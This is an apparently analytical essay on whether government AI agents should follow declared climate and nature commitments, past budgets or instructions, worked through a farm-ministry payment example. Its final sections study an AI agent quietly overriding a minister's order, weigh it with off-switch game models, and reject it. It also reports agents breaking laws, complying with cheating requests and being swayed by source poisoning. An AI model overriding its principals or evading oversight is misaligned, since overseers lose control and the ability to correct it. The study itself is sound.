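Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, make the most direct case for following what people say they aspire to. They argue that behaviour often reproduces the failures people want to escape. For instance, most people say they want accurate information, but they share false stories faster than true ones and reward AI systems for agreeing with them. In a European survey, 68 per cent agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services. A system that adapted to such habits would make them harder to change.

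One proposal is a minimum standard, or floor, that no user's preferences can override. A system should aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, but it must stay factually accurate, honest and lawful. If it can't do all of this at once, it declines the task. Above the floor, it can adapt to the many different values people hold.

This works well for some government misconduct. If officials in the farm ministry have been steering payments to their relatives, an agent shouldn't treat nepotism as the ministry's aim just because it appears in the record. The floor rules out nepotism, so the agent doesn't have to work out what the ministry really wants.

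The conflict between the promise and the budgets is harder to resolve. Kazeev and Phan list growth versus conservation among the legitimate trade-offs, where no outside benchmark shows that one side is right. They also say that choosing a contested goal is a trade-off of this kind, not a question of competence. So their argument doesn't imply that the agent should treat 150 million as the aspiration and 360 million as the flaw, despite the paper's slogan, "Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws".

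The lawfulness requirement doesn't settle the question either. Kazeev and Phan use "lawfulness" to mean predictable rules that apply to everyone alike, and they treat the requirement mainly as a ban on helping people evade or corrupt those rules. The ministry can pay out 360 million lawfully and uniformly under its own budget.

In many cases a government's conduct is wiser than its declarations, so an AI system would go wrong if it assumed that the declarations always express the government's better side. For example, a country may have a harsh criminal law that its police have quietly stopped enforcing because they think it cruel. A system that treated the law as the country's aspiration would restart the prosecutions. Or a government may promise to plant trees on 100,000 hectares of bog, then cut the programme's budget after learning that draining the bog would release more carbon than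 the trees would absorb. The system could only know that the conduct was wiser in these cases by judging the policies themselves.

Someone has to decide which position is the aspiration, and each candidate has a weakness. The ministry that drafted the promise would choose the promise. The developer has no mandate from voters, and parliament has one but passed the budgets. Kazeev and Phan answer a related objection by separating the legitimacy of a process from the quality of the norms it produces, since majorities have often endorsed unjust norms. That is true, but it helps less with a system that works for a government, because a budget binds officials through the process that produced it, even when they think the budget unwise.

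The requirement of honesty is the part of Kazeev and Phan's proposal most useful to the farm ministry. It would stop the agent from describing 360 million as "on course" for 150 million, even if an official wanted to read that. It would also restrain an agent that favoured the promise. An agent trying to get the meadows restored could exaggerate the risk of flooding to frighten ministers into a cut. Kazeev and Phan warn that a system rewarded for good outcomes may learn that well-meant lies work, and they rule out such lies even when they would do some good.

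### Does any one layer of preference have authority?

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, doubt that we can pick out one kind of preference as the real one. They describe four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, longer commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. These can conflict, they change over time, and people form them partly through the tools they use. If so, an AI system that tries to satisfy its principal's preferences also helps create them.

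They add that every method of learning preferences implicitly favours the preferences people have at a particular time. A system that imitates past behaviour favours the preferences people had at the start. Training on human ratings favours how people judge the result afterwards, while a typical social media feed favours the impulse of the moment. A ministry could correspondingly train the agent on old budgets, on officials' reviews of its finished plans, or on whatever gets approved fastest.

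Kanwal and Tran discuss a cautious rule, taken from work by Micah Carroll and colleagues, that allows an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every standard being considered. They object that this rule would often recommend doing nothing. In the farm case, any cut is worse judged by the budgets and any rise is worse judged by the promise, so only last year's sum passes. The rule seems neutral, but following it here continues the government's conduct.

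Kanwal and Tran would instead put limits on how the system may affect people over time. The first is a limit on conflict between layers. Write D for how strongly the layers disagree at time t, and γ for a discount factor between 0 and 1 that can give later conflict less weight. A policy is acceptable only if

Σ γᵗ D ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over the whole period and ε is the most conflict we are willing to tolerate.

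In a rough version for the ministry, let D be the distance in millions between each year's payments and the promised 150 million, set γ to 1, and allow a total of 300 over three years. If payments stay at 360 million, the total is 3 × 210 = 630, which exceeds the limit. If they fall to 290, 220 and then 150 million, the total is 140 + 70 + 0 = 210, which is within the limit. But if the agent persuades ministers to replace the promise with a target of 360 million, payments can stay where they are and the total is zero, because the formula rewards agreement between the layers regardless of which one changes.

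Kanwal and Tran suggest which side of a conflict to change. In their example, someone works long hours to support their family and ends up neglecting them. The remedy may be to change the work, because it was only a means. A budget is often a means too, but the finance ministry could reply that the promise was also a means, adopted to win goodwill abroad.

Under a second limit, people would have to endorse the whole course of events when they look back on it. A person can usually make that judgement, but for a government it might fall to whoever wins the next election, so the same plan could be aligned under one party and misaligned under another. The agent could also have influenced the judgement along the way, so Kanwal and Tran want separate safeguards against manipulation. They call their formal model a sketch that others will have to complete.

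### Changing the institutions as well

The proposals so far take the ministry as it is. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that this isn't enough because an AI system can perfectly serve an organisation that serves people badly. They propose aligning AI systems and institutions together. Their example is a social media user who wants meaningful connection. The platform records this as engagement, the company reports it as daily active users, and investors see it as quarterly revenue, so some of what the user cared about is lost at each step.

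Something similar can happen to a promise about nature. The government promises living meadows, the strategy turns this into a figure of 150 million, and the agriculture ministry judges its staff on whether they spend the year's budget by December. An agent that helps the staff is aligned with its immediate users, but the problem started with how the ministry measures their work. A legal duty to compare each draft budget with the country's targets would help here too, because the agent would have less conflict to interpret.

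Edelman and colleagues also think that systems need a richer record of values than a ranking of options or a list of principles. A ranking leaves out people's reasons for it, and principles written in plain text can turn into slogans. In their method, moral graph elicitation, an AI system interviews people about what they pay attention to when they make a hard choice. One question was how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some participants first wanted the chatbot to quote the Bible against abortion. On reflection, they cared about things like whether she could talk to a more experienced mentor. Participants then judged which considerations were wiser in which situations. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value had not won.

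Ministers might reach more agreement this way than by arguing about a total. The agriculture minister may care most about whether small farms survive, and the environment minister about whether the meadows hold water in winter. Paying small farms to keep their land wet would serve both aims. The method is less likely to help when the aims are incompatible. Ministers who know that rivals will read their answers also have a reason to give slogans, even in an interview.

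The approach has had few real tests. Edelman and colleagues describe their models of value as still mostly theoretical, and Kanwal and Tran object that the proposal describes what a coherent system should look like but gives no mechanism for producing one. Reforming a budget process could also take years, and the farm agent has to produce next year's figures. Edelman and colleagues also suggest that AI agents could represent citizens' values when regulation has to move quickly, but such an agent would add a third statement of the government's aims to the two that already conflict.

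### What developers tell their systems to do

Companies that build AI systems already have to say how far a system should look beyond the words of a request. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes what someone asks for from the goal behind the request. A person who asks Claude to fix one bug in a program presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention any other bugs it notices, though it need not fix them. Claude should also not assume too much about what people "really" want.

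Anthropic wrote this with ordinary users and businesses in mind, but it also fits the farm ministry fairly well. An agent that followed it would set the payments as asked and point out that they miss the 2030 target, but it wouldn't correct the total on its own initiative. Anthropic also wants Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. That reason for holding back applies less well to officials, since their decisions mostly affect other people. A better reason is that officials, unlike the agent, are accountable to ministers and parliament.

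OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* similarly says that a model should work to understand the user's goals and clarify uncertain details. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that when instructions conflict, the model should follow "the letter and spirit" of the one with higher authority. OpenAI's instructions come first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Models that carry out long tasks may fill in details that the instructions leave open, as long as they are careful about real-world side effects. Forty thousand payments to farms are a large side effect, so this caution seems to favour asking before choosing between 150 and 360 million.

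Neither company gives treaties special authority to instruct a system. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), text in the files a model reads has no authority by default, so the national strategy and the budgets would both count as information. The promise would become an instruction only if someone with authority made it one, for example by writing "follow the national biodiversity strategy" into the developer's settings. An official who later typed a request for 380 million would then be contradicting a higher-ranking instruction. If the settings said "follow the current budget", the same official could not get the system to follow the promise instead.

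Anthropic also had to decide what counts as its own will, since its employees may disagree. It gave final authority to its "legitimate decision-making processes" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*), so an employee can't simply claim to speak for the company. A government could adopt the same rule, which would stop a single official from redefining the national aims in a prompt. But the cabinet may have approved the promise just as properly as parliament passed the budgets, so the government would still have to rank the two. If it doesn't, whoever writes the settings will, which in the farm case probably means the agriculture ministry.

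## What would a system do if it followed treaties, conduct or instructions?

Before a government starts using an AI agent, it could decide whether its promises or its ministries' orders take priority. The most detailed proposal for doing this is treaty-following AI, in which an agent follows orders unless they would violate a treaty. If the farm ministry adopted this proposal, its agent would still carry out nearly every order, because the Paris Agreement and the Kunming-Montreal framework rule out very few individual actions.

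### How a treaty-following agent would work

Treaty-following AI grew out of the broader idea of law-following AI. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe agents that refuse illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. They think the case for such agents is stronger in government than in business. Officials often have legal immunity, and a president may pardon them, so suing or prosecuting them afterwards is a weak check. AI agents would weaken that check further, because they don't fear prison or disgrace.

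In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi apply the idea to relations between states. They worry about agents that are loyal to their government but indifferent to law. Such an agent might break a treaty without being told to, because it calculated that this would help its government. Other states could not tell whether the government had ordered the breach and might assume that it had. If a government could show that its agents refuse to break treaties, its promises would be more credible. The proposal is therefore mainly a way to make promises reliable, not to discover what a government wants.

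Two or more states would first agree on a text and designate it as the one their agents must respect. Each agent would then obey its own state, except where an action would breach that text. Maas and Olasunkanmi sketch a check that the agent could run before it accepts a goal or takes a step:

1. It looks for anything in the goal or plan that might conflict with the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant provision and works out what the provision could plausibly mean.
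3. If the text is unclear, it consults other international rules, or the rulings of a body that the treaty has set up, and ranks the possible meanings.
4. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach and compares this with a level of "acceptable legal risk".
5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and looks for another way to do the job. Otherwise it goes ahead.

Suppose a treaty bans cyberattacks on power grids, and an official asks an agent to find out why a neighbouring country keeps having blackouts. The agent could read public reports and satellite data. If its plan also included breaking into the grid's control system, it would drop that step and carry on with the rest.

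The fourth step involves a political choice. If the agent estimates a 10 per cent chance that an action is a breach, it will refuse under a limit of 5 per cent and go ahead under a limit of 20 per cent. Whoever sets the limit decides much of what the treaty means in practice. The states could write the limit into the treaty, but they would have to agree on it.

Maas and Olasunkanmi think the duty to obey the treaty belongs to the states, not to the AI agents themselves. For the states' agents, the text is a technical limit on what they may do, much like the documents that AI companies already use to shape their models' behaviour. This avoids having to treat software as a legal person, but a sophisticated agent could reason that treaties bind only states and therefore don't restrict it. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that the treaty could close this loophole by naming the agents it covers.

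They concentrate on new treaties about AI, which might, for example, limit automated AI research. They mention environmental law as a possible extension but leave existing treaties to later work, reasoning that a method that fails in the narrower case will probably fail elsewhere too. They therefore don't defend applying it to the Paris Agreement or the Kunming-Montreal framework.

### Difficulties with the text and its interpretation

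In dualist countries, where a treaty has no domestic force until parliament enacts it, an agent could follow either the treaty or the statute that enacts it. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that it could often use the treaty directly, because for the agent the text is only a technical standard. But an unenacted treaty would then constrain the ministry's software more than its staff, so an official could lawfully approve a payment that the agent had refused. Ministers who designated the treaty for the agent to follow would also be giving it domestic effects without asking parliament, a concern the dissenting judge raised in the Teoh case.

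States could also designate a text that doesn't legally bind them, which the agents would treat as strict law. Maas and Olasunkanmi wonder whether this would be a new kind of commitment, neither a treaty nor an ordinary political declaration. The Kunming-Montreal framework could be used this way, but some of its parties may have accepted ambitious targets because the wording was weak. An agent that enforced the targets strictly would hold those governments to more than they had agreed to.

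A treaty's meaning can also change after states sign it, as when later conference decisions made 1.5 °C the primary goal of the Paris Agreement. An agent that had only the 2015 text would have missed this change. It would need an up-to-date record of such decisions, but some older material is scattered or closed to the public.

The agents' own decisions could become part of that record. Maas and Olasunkanmi estimate that each agent might make tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions a year. If these counted as state practice, they could make the treaty's interpretation more stable, though Maas and Olasunkanmi expect this to be contentious. But if many agents misinterpreted the treaty in the same way, their decisions could make the mistake look like settled practice.

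Governments could also tamper with the sources. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite research on the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that has published as many as 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence AI models. Tests later found leading chatbots repeating its false narratives at least 33 per cent of the time. This was political propaganda, but a government that wanted a weaker climate treaty could similarly publish masses of legal commentary favouring its position. The treaty's parties could tell their agents to rely only on authenticated records, but this would help more with new documents than with what a model had already learned in training.

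An agent's written reasoning may not show how it reached its conclusion. In one experiment that Maas and Olasunkanmi describe, chatbots correctly explained how lawyers establish that a rule of customary law exists, but then relied on material such as reports by non-profit groups instead of the evidence from states that the method requires. Models also tend to agree with their users, so an agent in the agriculture ministry might keep finding interpretations that allow the ministry's payments. Human government lawyers do something similar. Two countries' agents could reach opposite but defensible conclusions about the same clause.

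The parties might decide to do without a faithful explanation. They could test each other's agents on many cases until they were satisfied with the answers, as people judge a court partly by whether it decides similar cases alike. This seems reasonable for common situations but is less reassuring for a rare one that nobody thought to test.

### Does the legal check work?

Osmond and Jego argue in *Mind The Gap* that the proposal takes its most important step for granted, which is that a language model weighs legal risk as a judge would. In their view, the model predicts likely text instead. They call the check "merely advanced prompt engineering" and recommend controls outside the model, such as limits on which systems it can reach.

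The farm ministry could use a control of this kind to enforce its own promise. Its payment software could reject any plan for 2030 with more than 150 million in harmful payments, whatever the agent had written about the law. But such a control needs a number or a clear category. If the duty is to do the utmost to cut emissions, a person or a model has to judge whether a country is meeting it.

The criticism is also a little unfair, because Maas and Olasunkanmi present their check as one possible design, list many of its weaknesses, and say that today's agents are probably too brittle for it. They cite evidence that models can argue about international law. AI-written submissions to the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock trial for law students, received average to superior scores, though the judges found their substantive analysis weak. These results don't show that a model would refuse an order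 because of a legal argument.

The available tests of whether agents obey the law are discouraging. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on ordinary requests that they could carry out lawfully or unlawfully, in areas such as data protection and consumer protection. The best model acted lawfully 55.3 per cent of the time and the worst 38.1 per cent. The researchers then gave the best model the relevant EU law and told it to comply, which is close to what a treaty-following agent would have to do, but this made little difference.

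The exact percentages deserve little weight. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The test covered only the first response to each request, included no environmental law, and did not require the models to check the law step by step. In one category, the models used the necessary tool in only about 30 per cent of trials, and the researchers had to discard the rest.

More recent agents still break rules they could easily follow. In *Copyright-Bench*, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) asked agents to do commercial jobs such as building websites and designing merchandise. The agents sometimes chose copyrighted works even though free alternatives were available. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, committed more violations under time pressure and when users had certain preferences. Both conditions could easily arise in a government ministry, for example when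 it has to spend its budget by December.

Models have become better at legal reasoning. O'Keefe and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored almost twenty percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on a leading legal benchmark. But even an agent that judged 99.9 per cent of the ministry's 40,000 payments correctly would get about 40 wrong.

### What could an agent refuse under the two agreements?

Even a perfectly reliable agent would refuse few orders. The table lists six orders and the grounds for refusing each, assuming the government has designated the relevant text.

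| Order | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|
| Cancel the new climate plan (NDC) that is due this year | Strong. The Paris Agreement requires each party to submit one |
| Draft a climate plan that is weaker than the last | Fairly strong. Each plan is meant to go further than the one before |
| Abolish every measure meant to achieve the plan, and replace none of them | Fairly strong. Parties must pursue such measures |
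| Leave fertiliser payments out of the official review of policies that raise emissions | Strong in a developed country, if it has also designated the UN climate convention |
| Raise the harmful farm payments to 380 million | Weak. The country could still be doing its utmost elsewhere |
| Pay one farmer to drain one meadow | Almost none |

The strongest grounds concern plans and reviews, which a government produces every few years. The farm agent would mostly deal with the last two orders. The Paris duty is one of effort, so the agent would have to examine the government's transport, energy and industrial policies before it could call a farm payment a breach. If it checked the payments one by one, it could approve all 40,000 without finding a breach, even if together they did serious damage.

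The method also works poorly when a government fails by doing nothing. If no official asks for a new climate plan, a treaty-following agent has no order to refuse. Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge that a treaty could require agents to act, but their basic definition covers only refusal. Much of the Paris shortfall consists of policies that governments never adopted, which an agent cannot create by refusing orders.

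An agent that gave more weight to the treaty's purpose would refuse more often. Under the Vienna Convention, interpreters must consider a treaty's "object and purpose", and the purpose of the Paris Agreement includes limiting warming. An agent could reason that any avoidable payment for draining meadows works against that purpose, but this would turn a duty of effort into a ban on individual payments, which goes well beyond the text. O'Keefe and colleagues note that designers of law-following agents would have to choose between literal and purposive interpretation. Here, that choice could determine whether the agent refuses.

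The non-binding Kunming-Montreal framework would block even less. Even if the government told the agent to treat the framework as strict law, it could not calculate the farm ministry's share of the worldwide $500 billion cut in harmful subsidies.

The government's own biodiversity strategy is more useful because it gives a figure of 150 million. But that figure applies only to 2030. An agent that refused only breaches of it could let the payments rise to 380 million next year and 400 million the year after. It would then have to reject any 2030 budget that didn't cut them by more than half in a single year. To prevent this, the government would have to add a limit for each year. If three budgets remain, equal cuts would give limits of 290, 220 and 150 million.

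Maas and Olasunkanmi expect that treaties written for agents could be much more detailed than ordinary ones, with obligations for individual sites. An environmental treaty could include annual limits for each country. They also warn that states may not agree on such long texts, and the $500 billion, which was left undivided, gives little reason to expect that they will. The method is better suited to treaties about separate acts. For example, an agent that issues import permits under the convention on trade in endangered species could check each shipment.

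### The farm case under four rules

The agreements leave the farm agent so much freedom that it still needs a rule for choosing next year's payments. The table applies the four possible answers introduced at the start to four situations. In the first, the official asks for payments "in line with the government's aims". In the second, the minister orders the agent to raise the harmful payments to 380 million. In the third, the cabinet formally drops the target of 150 million, and the official then repeats the vague request. In the fourth, the target stands and the request is vague, but the total budget falls from 1 billion to 900 million.

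The figures are for harmful payments next year. "Follow the commitment" assumes equal annual cuts, and "follow the conduct" assumes that the recent trend continues unless the budget falls.

| Situation | Follow the commitment | Follow the conduct | Follow instructions only | Report the conflict and ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague instruction | 290 million | 380 million | No clear answer; about 360 million if it reuses last year's rules | Presents 290 and 380 million and waits |
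| Order to raise payments | Keeps to 290 million and declines the order | 380 million | 380 million | Points out the broken promise, then pays 380 million if the minister confirms |
| Formal withdrawal | No target left, so it needs another guide | 380 million | About 360 million | Reports that the target has gone and asks whether to continue the trend |
| Budget cut to 900 million | 290 million | 324 million at last year's shares | No clear answer unless the payment rules cover shortfalls | Shows who would lose under each option and waits |

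With the vague instruction, following the commitment and following the conduct would produce budgets that differ by only 90 million of the 1 billion. The commitment would lead to 290 million in harmful payments and 710 million in others, and the conduct would lead to 380 million and 620 million. Both budgets therefore include at least 290 million in harmful payments and 620 million in others, so the agent could prepare that 910 million while it waited for a decision on the rest. It should still be careful about paying early, because a farmer who receives money to drain a meadow may start digging before ministers have decided.

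If the minister gives an explicit order, most of the rules agree. An agent following the conduct or instruction rule would pay 380 million, as would one following the asking rule once she confirms. Only an agent following the commitment rule would go against the order, and whether an agent should ever have the power to do so is a separate question. A treaty-following agent would also pay 380 million unless the government had designated a text with an annual limit, so treaty-following AI is much closer to following instructions than to following the commitment.

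Once the government formally withdraws its promise, none of the rules gives the agent a reason to cut payments to 150 million. The rules agree most here, but the agent has to recognise a real withdrawal. A cabinet decision that replaces the figure in the national strategy should count, but a remark by the agriculture minister should not. If the promise were a treaty like the Paris Agreement, an agent that followed the commitment would keep cutting until the notice period ended.

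The case where money is short is harder to decide than it looks. The commitment rule still gives 290 million, because cutting harmful payments saves money, and this leaves 610 million for everything else. But if the missing 100 million was meant to help farmers change their methods, the government may have promised the cut expecting that farmers would get this help. An agent that considered only the figure could then bankrupt farms that the government never meant to harm.

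The conduct rule also becomes ambiguous when the budget falls. The agent could keep harmful payments at last year's 36 per cent of the budget, which would be 324 million out of 900 million. It could just as well conclude that ministers wanted to protect these payments, since they had raised them three times, and take the whole shortfall from nature schemes. The past budgets don't show which option ministers would prefer, because ministers never faced a shortfall in those years.

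### If agents enforced every promise, would governments promise less?

An agent that always followed commitments would give governments more to lose by making promises. Suppose praise for promising a cut of 210 million is worth 10 points to ministers, and farmers' anger if the cut happens would lose them 30. If human officials have a one in five chance of carrying out the cut, the expected loss is 6 and the promise is worth making. An agent that always carried it out would raise the loss to 30, and ministers would rather stay silent.

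They might then promise a cut of only 50 million, if they valued the praise for it at 6 and the anger at minus 5. Nature could still benefit from this apparent retreat, because the modest promise produces a certain cut of 50 million, while the bold one produced an expected cut of 42 million, a fifth of 210 million. Nature would lose if ministers would promise no more than 30 million. The effect depends on how much ambition disappears and how often governments would have kept the bolder promise anyway. These numbers are invented, and the real ones would be very hard to estimate.

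Governments might instead remain committed to a treaty but remove its domestic effect, as Australia's government tried to do after the Teoh ruling. A government whose AI agent followed treaties would only have to change the agent's settings to do this.

Governments could also respond by making vaguer promises. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a similar risk, that automated compliance could enforce rules more strictly than legislators ever expected. They conclude that there are many laws that agents should probably not obey perfectly. An environment minister who had meant 150 million as an ambitious goal might write "substantially reduce" next time, which would give an agent very little to act on.

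In some negotiations, reliable agents could instead lead governments to promise more. In the earlier example of two countries that both fail to cut emissions, each would have good reason to sign an agreement if it could verify that the other's agents would carry out the cuts. This is the main attraction of treaty-following AI, but it works only if the agents control the emissions. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that a state might route forbidden work through another department's agents. A ministry could also give the job back to a human official.

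### What the other rules would encourage

If agents followed past conduct, promises would have even fewer consequences for governments than they do now, because no agent would act on them. The rule would also make it harder for a new government to change direction. Suppose an agent sets the harmful payments at the average of the last three budgets, and a new government orders a cut from 360 to 150 million. The next year, the agent would average 340, 360 and 150 million and propose about 283 million, nearly double what ministers had chosen. They would have to overrule it each year until the old budgets dropped out of the average.

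The conduct rule usefully prevents ministers from directing the agent through speeches alone. If they want it to protect meadows, they have to spend money on protecting them. But a new government has no budgets of its own in its first year, so the agent would start by following the wishes of the government that voters had just removed.

An agent that follows only instructions gives ministers a clear reason to say what they want, because it won't work that out for them. It also lets them avoid responsibility by being vague. Studies cited by Maas and Olasunkanmi found that people who delegate to AI agents often find ways to get dishonest behaviour without asking for it directly. Agents also complied with requests to cheat much more often than human helpers did. An official who wrote "keep the farmers' union happy" could get a budget that broke the promise without ordering it.

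The time officials spend answering the agent depends on what it asks about. If it sent them a question about each of the 40,000 farms, and each answer took 15 minutes, they would spend 10,000 hours answering, roughly a year's work for six people. Questions about 1 per cent of the farms would take 100 hours, and officials could answer a single question about the total in one meeting. O'Keefe and colleagues make a similar point about law-following agents, which would lose much of their efficiency if they had to consult a lawyer about every legal question. For the farm ministry, an early answer about the total would settle most of the individual cases.

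Ministers may still prefer not to answer, because choosing 290 million would anger the farmers' union and choosing 380 million would put their broken promise in writing. They can avoid both until the payments are due. The agent then needs a default, and the obvious choice, last year's figure, continues the conduct that the question was about. The ministry could make it harder for ministers not to answer by setting a deadline and having the agent send unanswered questions to the cabinet, where the environment and finance ministers would also see them.

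## May a system act for the declared goal against its government's instructions?

Suppose the minister reads the agent's warning about the broken promise and still orders 380 million in harmful payments. The agent runs the payment software, so it could send out only 290 million, the amount that steady progress towards 150 million would require. Ministers might not notice until farmers complained. Most people would call this disobedience, but someone could argue that the agent was serving the government better than the minister was.

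### The argument for overriding

The argument runs as follows:

1. The government itself declared the goal.
2. Its institutions are failing to reach it.
3. The losses are irreversible, so a later government can't make up for the failure.
4. Therefore, a system that acts for the goal is carrying out the government's own will.

An argument from the declared goal is more persuasive than a claim that the AI system knows what is good for the country. Nobody has to trust the system's values, because the goal came from the government.

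The government did declare the goal, but a declaration can have several motives. *Shaming Paris* (Melnick and Smith, 2025) models a country where a Green and a Brown party commit to emission cuts and then choose their policies, while voters anticipate what each party would do. If real pledges work like this, a declared goal is partly meant to influence an election. In the farm case, it is also unclear whether the environment ministry spoke for the whole government.

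Anyone who claims that institutions are failing assumes that they are still trying to reach the goal. When a parliament raises the payments three times, it is hard to tell from its conduct whether it is failing to keep its promise or has decided that it no longer wants to.

Some of the losses are irreversible. A farmer can rewet a drained meadow by blocking the ditches, but that won't bring back a butterfly whose last population lived there. However, overriding the minister can also cause permanent harm, for example if a small farm goes bankrupt because a payment it was counting on never arrives. Irreversibility is a better reason for delaying the most damaging payments until someone has reviewed them than for letting the agent choose the total.

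Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. A man who says he wants to lose weight has not authorised his brother to lock the fridge. The smoker who gave a friend 500 to keep if she bought cigarettes did give such authority. A government could do the same by passing a law that requires the agent to cap the payments at 290 million. The agent would then be following an instruction when it refused to pay more, but no such law exists in the farm case.

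### When is it better to ask?

Someone who favours overriding instructions might answer that authority matters less than results. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) offers a way to compare the results of acting and asking. In its model, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once without asking, announce its plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

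Suppose the farm agent thinks that its cut has an 80 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the government. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that the cut is worth −20, perhaps because it would ruin farms that ministers meant to protect. If the minister blocks the cut, the result is worth 0. The table shows what the agent can expect, where e is the probability that the minister makes the wrong decision. (The numbers are invented.)

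| What the agent does | If the cut is good | If the cut is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts alone | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Asks a minister who always judges rightly | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Asks a minister who errs with probability e | 10(1 − e) | −20e | 8 − 12e |

Asking a perfect judge is worth twice as much as acting alone because she blocks the cut only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never gains by bypassing a human who always judges correctly. If the robot thinks the action could turn out either way, it strictly gains by asking. The human's answer gives useful information even to a robot that is already fairly confident.

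If the minister errs with probability e, asking is better only when 8 − 12e is more than 4, so e must be below one third. If she decides by tossing a coin, e is one half and asking is worth only 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

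Saying that a government's institutions are failing means saying that e is large, but the kind of error also matters. A government that neglects nature mostly blocks good cuts and rarely approves bad ones. If the minister blocked half of all good cuts but never approved a bad one, asking would be worth 0.8 × 10 × 0.5 = 4, the same as acting alone. If the minister blocked fewer than half, asking would be better than acting alone.

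### Who estimates the error rate?

The agent has to estimate both the minister's error rate, e, and the value of the cut, and it may get either wrong. Suppose it is 95 per cent confident that the cut is good. Asking is then better only if the minister errs less than about 10 per cent of the time. If she errs 20 per cent of the time, the agent expects 8.5 from acting alone and 7.4 from asking, so it acts. But if the true chance that the cut is good is only 60 per cent, acting alone is worth −2 and asking is worth 3.2, so the agent's overconfidence has led it to bypass the minister when it badly needed her judgement.

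An agent that was completely certain what its government wanted would bypass any minister who ever made a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that a robot overseen by a less than fully rational human will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what the human wants. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that too much uncertainty makes a system ineffective, while too little makes it hard to correct.

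A deeper problem is that the agent can't estimate e, which requires counting the minister's errors, without already knowing which decisions were right. If it assumes that the promise of 150 million is right, it will count every budget above that path as an error and conclude that the government is failing. It would reach the same conclusion about a government that had changed its mind for good reasons. The argument for overriding would then be circular, because the agent would be using the promise to prove that the government can't be trusted to say whether it still wants the promise.

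Later work has relaxed some of the model's assumptions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake, which fits climate policy poorly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any pattern of human error and any beliefs on the robot's part, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics, but nobody has those statistics for governments. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers cases where the human and the system each know something the other doesn't, and finds that always deferring can then be the wrong choice even if the human is rational. In a ministry, an agent can often fix this by telling the minister what it knows.

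### Berlin's warning about the "real" will

Even an agent with accurate estimates would have no right to describe its decision as the government's own. The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin criticised this kind of claim in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, a lecture he gave at Oxford in 1958. He begins with the harmless idea that a free person is her own master. People then divide the self into a rational, far-sighted higher part and an impulsive lower part. They may go on to identify the higher self with something larger than any person, such as a church, a state or "the great society of the living and the dead and the yet unborn". Whoever speaks for that larger self can then force people to act and claim that they chose to.

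Berlin accepts that it is sometimes justifiable to force people to serve a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. He objects to pretending that this is what they want. He calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses.

An advocate of overriding can fairly reply that the government did choose the goal. The figure of 150 million comes from its own strategy, not from someone's idea of what a wiser government would want, so the case is stronger than many that Berlin had in mind. But the government also chose the three budgets, and the minister has just chosen 380 million. An agent that treats the promise as the government's real will and the budgets as a lapse is dividing the government into a higher and a lower self, which Berlin warned against.

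Berlin wrote about people, and overruling a ministry takes something from the people it governs, though the ministry itself doesn't suffer. Berlin distinguishes the question "Who governs me?" from the question of how much the government interferes. An agent that paid out 290 million might interfere with farmers no more than the ministry does, and some citizens would prefer its budget. But voters can't remove the agent the way they could remove the minister who set the old figure.

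An honest agent that favours the cut must therefore present it as its own recommendation. It can say that the government once promised the cut, that the promise still seems wise, and that the minister disagrees. These statements are all true, and they leave the minister free to answer.

### Does an environmental emergency change who may decide?

Political theorists have debated whether governments may set democracy aside to protect the environment. Their debate concerns governments and citizens, so it applies to an AI agent only by analogy.

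David Shearman and Joseph Smith, two Australian academics, argued against democracy in a 2007 book. Hulme, in *My 2007 'Climate Book of the Year'*, quotes them as calling liberal democracy "an impediment to finding ecologically sustainable solutions for the planet". They expected democracy to fail and give way to authoritarian rule anyway, so they thought it better to prepare for rule by scientifically trained experts. But according to their publisher, ABC-CLIO, they did not claim that existing authoritarian governments do better. Hulme also notes that they wavered between praising philosopher kings and asking only for a "reformed democracy".

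Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, gives a more careful argument. A government has what he calls foundational legitimacy if it can keep its citizens safe, now and in the future, and contingent legitimacy if it uses its power in ways they find acceptable, which today usually means respecting democracy and individual rights. Normally a government can do both. When it can't, he argues, safety comes first, because people have to be alive and reasonably secure to enjoy their rights. Many democracies accepted this during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they restricted movement and delayed elections.

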